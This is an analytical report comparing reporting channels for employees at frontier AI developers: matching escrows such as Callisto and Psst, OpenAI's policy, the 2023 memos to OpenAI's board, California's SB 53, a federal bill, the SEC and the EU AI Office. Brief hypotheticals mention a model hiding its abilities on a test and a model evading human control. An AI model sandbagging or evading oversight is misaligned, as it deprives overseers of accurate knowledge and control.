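This approach would work much less well for an accusation against a company. An airport can inspect its own paint without much embarrassment, but the organisation best able to check a report of a concealed AI test may be the one that concealed it. Removing the identifying details would also be harder. Airline and air-taxi pilots alone filed 4,695 reports in February 2026, while a description of one unusual test may narrow the possible sources to five people, and deleting enough detail to protect them could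 delete the accusation too.

Destroying the names also prevents NASA from finding out whether the same person wrote two similar reports that later look suspicious. This does little harm when the reports only lead someone to recheck a runway sign, but it would matter more if a group of employees sent false reports to delay a rival team's model. A five-day wait could also be too long for a warning about a model due for release the next day, so an AI version of the system would need someone to read new reports every day.

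### Matching escrows

A matching escrow holds a report until another report about the same matter arrives. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed one mainly for sexual harassment, where many victims would support an existing complaint but do not want to make the first one. A victim could deposit an allegation with a neutral agent, who would forward it to the authorities only if someone else accused the same person.

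Neither victim would know whether she was the first to report. This reduces the fear of being the only accuser and improves the evidence, because the second person cannot copy an allegation she has never heard. The deposit also leaves a record made close to the time of the event, even if a match takes years.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where some professors harassed between one and four students. Without an escrow, each victim had a 10% chance of making the first complaint. When an escrow was available, 5% of those who would have complained directly used it instead, as did 15% of those who would have stayed silent. Two deposits about the same professor triggered an investigation.

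| Students harassed | Chance of investigation without an escrow | Chance with an escrow | Deposits that never found a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 63.6% |
| Average | 27.3% | 31.2% | 74.0% |

In the simulation, the escrow helped on average, but it protected professors who harassed only one student, because some victims who would otherwise have complained directly made a deposit that could never be matched. Requiring three deposits left 97.1% of them unmatched and made investigations slightly rarer than with no escrow. The escrow also did slight harm when 70% of victims were already willing to complain directly. Ayres and Unkovic based their assumptions on informally asking professors and students, so the simulation shows when an escrow might help but not how much a real one would.

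The AI cases that resemble a repeat offender are patterns, such as managers overruling safety staff before several launches. If a different team saw each decision, an escrow could bring their reports together. A single concealed test is much harder to corroborate this way, because only the few people who knew about it could file a matching report.

The small-team formula gives the chance of that match if q now means the probability that a colleague makes a deposit. If the escrow made colleagues three times as likely to come forward, raising q from 5% to 15%, a report from a team of five would have a 48% chance of a match, up from 19%. If the employee wanted two colleagues to join instead of one, the chance would fall to 11%.

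The American nonprofit Callisto built the best-known working escrow, which handles cases of sexual misconduct. Callisto says people with a university email address can enter a unique identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media account. If another person enters the same identifier, a counsellor contacts each of them separately.

Callisto's first version sent matched reports to the university office that handles sexual misconduct, but a report by the New York Health Foundation, which funded Callisto, described plans to connect people to a lawyer instead. Callisto now stresses that it is not a reporting service and that survivors decide whether to take formal action. The change gives survivors more control, but a match no longer guarantees that an investigator will hear about the case.

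*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites figures from 13 universities that used Callisto. Survivors who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. The first comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because people who look for a reporting website may already be more inclined to report. Neither figure separates the effect of matching from the effect of a clear, private form.

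Figures on matches are less consistent. Callisto says 15% of entries in a two-year pilot were matched. A law firm's article, *Callisto*, gives a figure of about 1 in 40 survivors who chose matching. The first figure is a share of entries and the second a share of people, and they may cover different periods. By either figure, most people who deposit a report wait without getting a match.

Early escrows also required depositors to trust a single organisation, which a powerful person could bribe, hack or sue. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) describes a system that reveals accusations only when a set number of people have accused the same person. Arun and colleagues designed one that also lets each depositor choose that number.

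The system splits each report into coded pieces and divides them among several independent organisations. If there were five, at least three would have to cooperate to open a report, and two would learn nothing by combining their pieces. The software compares coded versions of the key details, which match only if the details are identical.

Suppose three people file matching reports. The first wants at least two reports in total before anyone sees theirs, the second wants three, and the third wants five. The system reveals none of them, because three reports are too few for the third person. If a fourth person files a report with a minimum of three, the system reveals the first two reports and the new one, but keeps the third person's report sealed.

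Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want 50 fellow accusers, or even 5,000. That could work for a complaint about a companywide policy, but if only five people know about a test, no more than five can report it.

Their design also hides when people use the system. All employees could register when they join a company, so that registering would not look suspicious later. The organisations would file dummy reports at random times to disguise the real ones. Arun and colleagues built a prototype that ran fast enough for ordinary use, but a prototype cannot show whether frightened employees would trust the system.

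Encryption does not determine whether two reports describe the same event. A safety failure has no identifier, like a phone number, that every witness would enter the same way. One engineer might write that a model "hid its ability on the biology test" and another that "we released it with a bad evaluation", and both could mean the same event. If a form has three fields and two witnesses choose the same answer to each 80% of the time, all three answers will match only about 51% of the time.

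Broader categories produce more matches, but some will be wrong. Of two reports labelled "OpenAI, safety testing", one might concern a rushed schedule and the other a deliberate cover-up. Ayres and Unkovic warn that forwarding poorly matched complaints can leave the person who made the more serious one as exposed as if they had complained alone. A company's internal incident number would be a better identifier, if the incident has one and both witnesses know it.

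A match may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the two depositors may share an informant or have planned a false report together. To detect collusion, Ayres and Unkovic suggest checking whether two accusers studied at different times or live in different cities. This test helps little with two people on the same AI team, who will almost always know each other.

A company that suspects a leak could also have a loyal employee deposit a false report about the same failure to see whether it matches. Arun and colleagues call this a probing attack and admit that every escrow is vulnerable to it. Their main defence is to attach a real identity to every report and reveal it after a match, so that a false reporter risks punishment. But the identities are all revealed at the same time, and by then the company's spy may have learned what the company wanted to know.

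### Psst

Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, offers matching to technology workers, including those at AI companies. Its online "Safe" opened in January 2025. TIME reported that an employee could either ask to speak to a free lawyer at once, anonymously if they preferred, or ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else raised a similar concern.

The employee picks their industry, employer and subject from drop-down lists, and Psst's lawyers look for matches. They connect two matched people only if both agree. The group can then decide whether to go to a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress. According to Jones, Psst had five employees in August 2025 and was still matching reports by hand while it developed software to do so.

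The Safe encrypts reports, but a lawyer can decrypt them, and an opponent could sue Psst to try to get the key. Psst tells people not to use a work device and says that legal privilege protects what they share, but privilege does not protect against hacking.

There is little evidence yet about Psst's results. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations, reports that Psst received roughly 100 requests for help in its first year. Fifty-five people submitted something through a trial version of the Safe. Psst's co-founder, Jennifer Gibson, said the system had found at least one match but that she could not give details. Most people who contacted Psst wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away.

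One match is too few to show that matching works. It also doesn't show that matching fails, because fifty-five people spread across the technology industry and government were unlikely to include two witnesses to the same event. The figures are better evidence that employees want legal advice, which helps them whether or not a colleague comes forward.

Psst's best-known cases also relied more on lawyers and existing groups than on the Safe. Psst helped Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, find a lawyer for his lawsuit accusing Meta of ignoring security flaws. It also represented former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting its climate benefits. Gibson told TIME that Microsoft could not immediately tell which member of the group had supplied the information.

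In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes to improve the Safe. Nora Trapp, who described the work, explains several ways to prove that someone works at a company without telling the company. In one, the employee emails a computer-generated grocery list from their work address to their personal one, so the company sees only a shopping list. The company's mail server automatically adds a digital signature, and the employee gives the signed email to the Safe's software as proof.

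Confirming that a person controls a company email address would have stopped the food-delivery hoax, but it does not prove that the person saw a failed test. An employee whom managers had sent to search for leaks would also pass this check. Psst's lawyers therefore need to question each new person who comes forward before revealing that a matching report exists, since even that fact could help the company.

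The lab also built a version in which several servers hold pieces of each encrypted report and release them only after a match on company and subject. Gibson has said she would like not to see reports herself until then. This would make the Safe harder to attack, but nobody would notice if a sealed report described a model about to be released. AIWI's *Psst.org* says Psst can fast-track urgent cases, but it can do so only if a person reads the report or the employee marks it as urgent.

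When depositing a report, an employee could set a date to stop waiting for a colleague to come forward. Ayres and Unkovic wanted depositors to remain free to report alone at any time, and setting a date would give the employee a plan for doing so. If no colleague had come forward by then, a lawyer would ask the employee whether to take the report to an investigator who could examine the company's records. For a warning about Friday's release, the date might be the morning after the deposit.

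## How today's reporting channels hold names and check claims

An employee who decides to report a safety failure has to choose where to send the report. The options can be compared on five questions: who learns the employee's name, who can overrule a promise to protect it, who checks the claim, what evidence the checker can see, and what the employee hears back. None of the channels now open to staff at frontier AI developers does well on all five.

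### Company channels

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal reporting policy. On 12 January 2026 it replaced that three-page policy with a thirteen-page version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier developer and judged that it at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

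OpenAI promises to share a reporter's name only on a "strict need-to-know basis", and the company decides who needs to know. Employees can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline whose metadata OpenAI says it cannot access. This protects them from a search of the hotline's records, but a manager could still identify them from the incident they describe. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote an internal report.

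OpenAI makes a firmer promise to staff in the European Union. It may not reveal their identity, or details that point to it, to anyone beyond authorised personnel without their explicit consent, unless a law requires it. It will warn them first where it legally can. AIWI found no such consent rule for staff elsewhere.

OpenAI's response to a report depends on how the company classifies it. If the report alleges misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. If it raises an AI safety concern, the compliance team and its experts ask whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. If a report says that managers overruled a safety team, the review could therefore find that the proper people made the decision, even if it was a bad one.

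The same event can be both misconduct and a safety concern. OpenAI lists intentional breaches of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, as a safety concern. An employee who thinks managers skipped a test they knew was compulsory should say so clearly, because the alleged intent makes it misconduct.

The classification also affects how soon the employee hears back. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review has finished. AIWI welcomed the deadlines as a general improvement, but they appear only in the part of the policy about misconduct. AIWI also found no way for an employee to appeal the outcome to the board's safety committee.

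Anthropic has published a narrower policy on breaches of its safety commitments, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2024 version promised staff an anonymous way to report a suspected breach to the executive in charge of the commitments, or to the board if the report was about that executive. This is more useful to an employee who knows that Anthropic skipped a promised test than to one who has found a danger the commitments did not anticipate.

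In January 2026 AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblower policies, though they may have internal ones. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including Google and xAI, promise to inform their workers about their policy every year. But outsiders cannot compare an unpublished policy with the law, and employees may have to look it up on a work computer when they least want to use one.

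### The 2023 memos to OpenAI's board

A confidential internal report can also go straight to the board. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, sent the three directors who did not work for the company a 52-page memo about Sam Altman, the chief executive. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He also wrote a memo about Greg Brockman, the company's president. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

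In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described how he had prepared the memo. He said he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he had fully believed what she told him. The memo stated, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who attributed it to another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, said in 2024 that the firm had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between it and OpenAI. The directors could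 have got that account by phoning someone outside the company.

The memo's length is therefore weak evidence of how many sources it had. One of its better-supported claims, reported by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, was about a safety review. Altman had told Murati that, according to the legal department, GPT-4 Turbo did not need approval from the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. She had first-hand knowledge of both conversations, and the lawyer could confirm his part.

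The directors also had evidence of their own. They spoke to Murati, who later told staff that the directors had contacted her first and that Altman already knew everything she told them. Helen Toner, one of the three directors, made two complaints in 2024 that did not depend on Murati's screenshots. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

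But the board did not ask Altman to respond before dismissing him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, then threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. He has said that he disagrees with Toner's recollection of events, and that he should have handled a dispute with a director with "more grace and care".

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns.

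WilmerHale's conclusion does not show that Sutskever's claims were false, since conduct can be dishonest without requiring dismissal. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot tell which claims the firm tested or what it found about each.

Unlike almost all other recipients of a confidential report, the directors could ask for the company's records and question its executives. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. Altman might have found out about a private inquiry by an outside lawyer, as Sutskever feared. But before anyone lost a job, the inquiry could have separated what Murati had witnessed from what she had only heard.

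The promised secrecy didn't last either. The *New York Times* reported Murati's role in March 2024, and Sutskever later had to name her under oath in a lawsuit that neither of them had filed. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff when it announced WilmerHale's findings.

### California's internal and government channels

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to provide parts of such a hotline. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses.

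This route would have been better than Sutskever's in one respect, because the directors would have routinely received the reports. But the company itself still checks the claim. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not define "reasonable" and would apparently let a company's own lawyers run the process. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, although the company may provide all three in practice.

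An employee can instead report to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The older law that created the attorney general's hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but it does not clearly protect the name afterwards. The Institute therefore goes slightly too far when it writes that the state's outside channels have no confidentiality requirements. The California Legislature also exempted these employees' reports from public-records requests, so a company cannot get a copy simply by filing a request.

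The attorney general can investigate breaches of SB 53, but has no clear mandate to step in if a model is dangerous and the company has broken no law. SB 53 also does not entitle employees to learn what happened to the reports they made to the state. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of these reports, which could show how many people use the channel but not whether a particular report was accurate.

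### The dispute over SB 53

SB 53 gives different protection to two groups of people:

- All employees in California can report that their company has broken SB 53 or another law. This includes failing to report a serious incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or ignoring the company's own published safety framework.
- Only "covered employees" can rely on the law when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. They are the staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

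A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade human control.

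In its analysis of an earlier draft of the law, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that experts who warn about AI models need stronger protection because the models are complex and opaque and regulators barely oversee them. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that it was the first law he knew of to protect reports about unsafe practices that might be legal. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that protecting too many people could let some of them use the law unfairly against companies and expose trade secrets.

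Laws protecting employees who report dangers existed before Wiener's law applied the idea to AI companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an earlier guide from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. New York and several federal safety laws have similar rules, and none of these laws sets a 50-casualty threshold.

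Critics object to both limits. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members as well as employees, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them. The Signals Network, which had supported an early draft, called the change concerning. Frontier developers often hire contractors to find weaknesses by attacking their models, so the people most likely to find a dangerous flaw may have no protection when they report it. Employees may not know whether they count as "covered". The Institute thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the narrow definition.

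SB 53's casualty threshold can exclude a risk with more expected deaths than one it covers. Suppose one model would certainly kill 49 people, and another has a 1% chance of killing 1,000. The first is not a catastrophic risk under the law. The second could be, if a court considers a 1% chance material, although the expected number of deaths is only 10. A danger that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not count either.

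The threshold would also have mattered to an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. The listed dangers include a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight, but the employee would have needed reason to expect more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 casualties. If the employee knew of a rule in OpenAI's own safety framework that the company had broken, a report of that violation would have been easier to protect.

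The Public Press seems mistaken in reporting that SB 53 leaves employees who warn of a danger mostly unprotected until someone has been hurt. The law protects a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which can exist before any harm. The newspaper drew its conclusion from the definition of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. That definition determines which events a company must report to the state and helps determine who is covered, but it does not limit covered employees to reporting past harm. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, complained that an employee would have to "demonstrably prove" how much damage a risk would cause, but the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe".

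The penalties are a more serious weakness. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a frontier developer "large". The employee can also sue for damages and legal fees and ask a court to stop the retaliation early. Those are probably greater deterrents for a big company than the fine.

Federal trade secret law leaves another gap. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who shows California officials a confidential test result because the model is dangerous, without suspecting that the company broke the law, may not be immune.

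In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch consider the law's written protections inadequate but think the state could interpret them generously enough to make them work. A published statement from the attorney general about which jobs are covered would help most, since employees could read it before taking any risk.

### The federal bill and reasonable belief

Congress has been considering broader protection since 2025. Six senators from both parties, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May that year, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. AIWI lists a companion bill in the House.

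In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had not gone beyond the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The full Senate had therefore not adopted the amendment, and American AI employees still had no federal law written specifically to protect them.

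The proposal would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the original bill covers employees and independent contractors who report to Congress, regulators or a supervisor. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. AIWI wants Congress to add court orders that stop retaliation early, a ban on contracts that discourage reporting, and protection for going public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

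The federal proposal, like SB 53, protects an employee who has a reasonable belief, which means that the employee sincerely believes the report and that a person with similar training and the same information could reach the same conclusion. This standard is much easier to meet than corroboration. One engineer who reads one alarming test result can meet it alone, even if the test later turns out to have been faulty.

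The bar is low because employees have to decide whether to report before anyone can investigate. Suppose ten employees each make an honest report with a 40% chance of being true, the figure for a single source in the earlier example. On average, four will be right, but none of the ten can know in advance whether their own report is. A law that protected only accurate reports would discourage all of them. A law that required a second source would push them to question colleagues and copy files before reporting, and many sources are identified that way.

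A reasonable belief is enough to protect the person who reports it, but not to prove the claim. An official who receives a protected report may have good reason to open an inquiry but far too little evidence to accuse the company. SB 53 also treats retaliation as a separate question from whether the report is true. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

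Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to report anonymously through the company's internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim legal protection. The Institute points out that someone with a sincere but poorly founded fear could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim for retaliation under this part of the law.

### Filing anonymously with the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the most developed system for receiving reports without learning who sent them. Since August 2011, its rules have required anonymous people who want to be eligible for a reward to report through a lawyer. The client signs a form under penalty of perjury. The lawyer checks the client's identity, keeps the signed form and certifies to the SEC that they made the check. The SEC can then investigate and send questions through the lawyer.

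The client must also agree in advance that the lawyer will hand over the signed form if the SEC suspects deliberate lies. This discourages lying without exposing honest sources at the start. A client who qualifies for a reward must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays. The reward is 10% to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects in a case worth more than a million dollars. The SEC may also have to disclose identifying information to a defendant in a public case.

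SEC staff can demand records and testimony, so they are much better placed than a journalist to check a claim. But the claim has to involve a possible breach of securities law. For example, an employee could report that an AI company told investors a model had passed a safety test when it had failed, but the SEC would probably have no grounds to act on the failed test alone. The SEC also discloses very little about its investigations, so the employee may hear nothing for years.

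The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. Without a lawyer's identity check, a recipient counting anonymous reports could badly overestimate how many people were worried.

An employee who reports only inside the company has weaker protection. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's reward programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC from retaliation. Other laws may cover an internal report, but an employee who relies on Dodd-Frank needs to have contacted the SEC before the company retaliates.

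### The EU AI Office

The European Commission opened its AI Act reporting tool on 24 November 2025. An employee can report in any official EU language without giving a name, and use an encrypted inbox to answer questions and follow the report's progress. The AI Office runs the tool and enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the office that receives a report also has the power to demand documents and test a model.

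A separate law, the EU Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report from retaliation. According to Kodama and Chen, it covers reports under the AI Act from August 2026, for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. To be protected, a person must have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it. The directive also protects people who report anonymously and are later identified.

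An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool but usually cannot rely on the directive for protection. The EU's code of practice offers weaker protection, because companies that signed it promise not to retaliate against anyone who, on reasonable grounds, gives the authorities information about serious risks from their models. An American court might not let an employee enforce that promise, but the AI Office could take a breach into account.

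Under the directive, authorised staff who know a reporter's name must keep it secret unless the reporter agrees to disclosure or the law requires it for an investigation or court case. National authorities must normally give feedback within three months, or six in complicated cases. The directive sets no such deadline for the AI Office.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, which SB 53 does not explicitly do. An employee can go public if earlier reports brought no suitable action in time. They can also do so if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence. OpenAI describes these exceptions in the European part of its policy.

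### Asking an expert first

Third Opinion, AIWI's consultation service, is for employees who are unsure whether they have anything to report. The employee asks a question anonymously through a secure platform and works with AIWI to choose independent experts to consult. An engineer might ask whether a sudden drop in performance on one kind of test usually means that a model is hiding an ability.

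The experts see only the question, so they cannot check whether the drop happened, but their answer can still help the employee. If two specialists say that such a result would be alarming, the employee has a better argument for reasonable belief, though using it later may mean admitting to having asked. If they explain that a common software fault produces the same pattern, the employee can look for the fault before accusing anyone. The employee needs to word the question carefully, because AI safety is a small field and an expert may recognise an unusual test.

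### Whether employees trust the channels

Laws and policies show what a channel is supposed to provide, but not whether employees know about it or would use it. The Movchan survey of AI workers who kept quiet in meetings did not measure whether they knew of an anonymous hotline or trusted the people who ran it, so it cannot be used to rank the channels.

AIWI warns employees about internal reporting in particular. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share depends partly on how many people use each channel, so it can't by itself show that internal reporting is riskier. If 900 employees report internally, 100 report to the government, and companies retaliate against 10% of each group, internal reporters will make up 90 of the 100 retaliation cases even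 though both groups face the same risk.

The companies could provide better evidence of how well their internal reporting channels work. For OpenAI's Integrity Line, useful figures would include how many reports it receives, how many lead to a change, and how many of the people who used it still work at the company a year later. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to measure how well its system works or to report on it to staff or the public. Employees often talk to reporters, which suggests that some find the internal channels inadequate, though the news stories rarely reveal whether they tried those channels first.

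### The channels compared

The table shows the usual position for an employee in the United States who uses each channel as its rules intend.

| Channel | Who learns the name | Who can overrule the promise | Who checks the claim | What the checker can see | What the employee hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Staff who need to know, or nobody on the Integrity Line | The company or a court | The compliance team and experts, or an investigator for misconduct | Company records and staff | An update within 30 days for misconduct, otherwise the end of the review |
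| SB 53 internal process | Nobody, if the report is anonymous | A company that works out who wrote it | The company | Company records and staff | Monthly updates |
| California's attorney general | Officials who handle the report | Officials after the initial review, or a court | State investigators, if the company may have broken a law | Records they can demand | Nothing guaranteed |
| SEC, through a lawyer | The lawyer, and the SEC before it pays a reward | The SEC if it suspects lies, or a court | SEC staff, for securities violations | Records and testimony they can demand | Often nothing for years |
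| EU AI Office | Nobody, if the report is anonymous | A legal duty to disclose a name the employee has given | AI Office staff | Documents and models | Updates through the inbox, with no fixed deadline |
| Third Opinion | Nobody | There is no name to reveal | Nobody | Only the question | The experts' answer |
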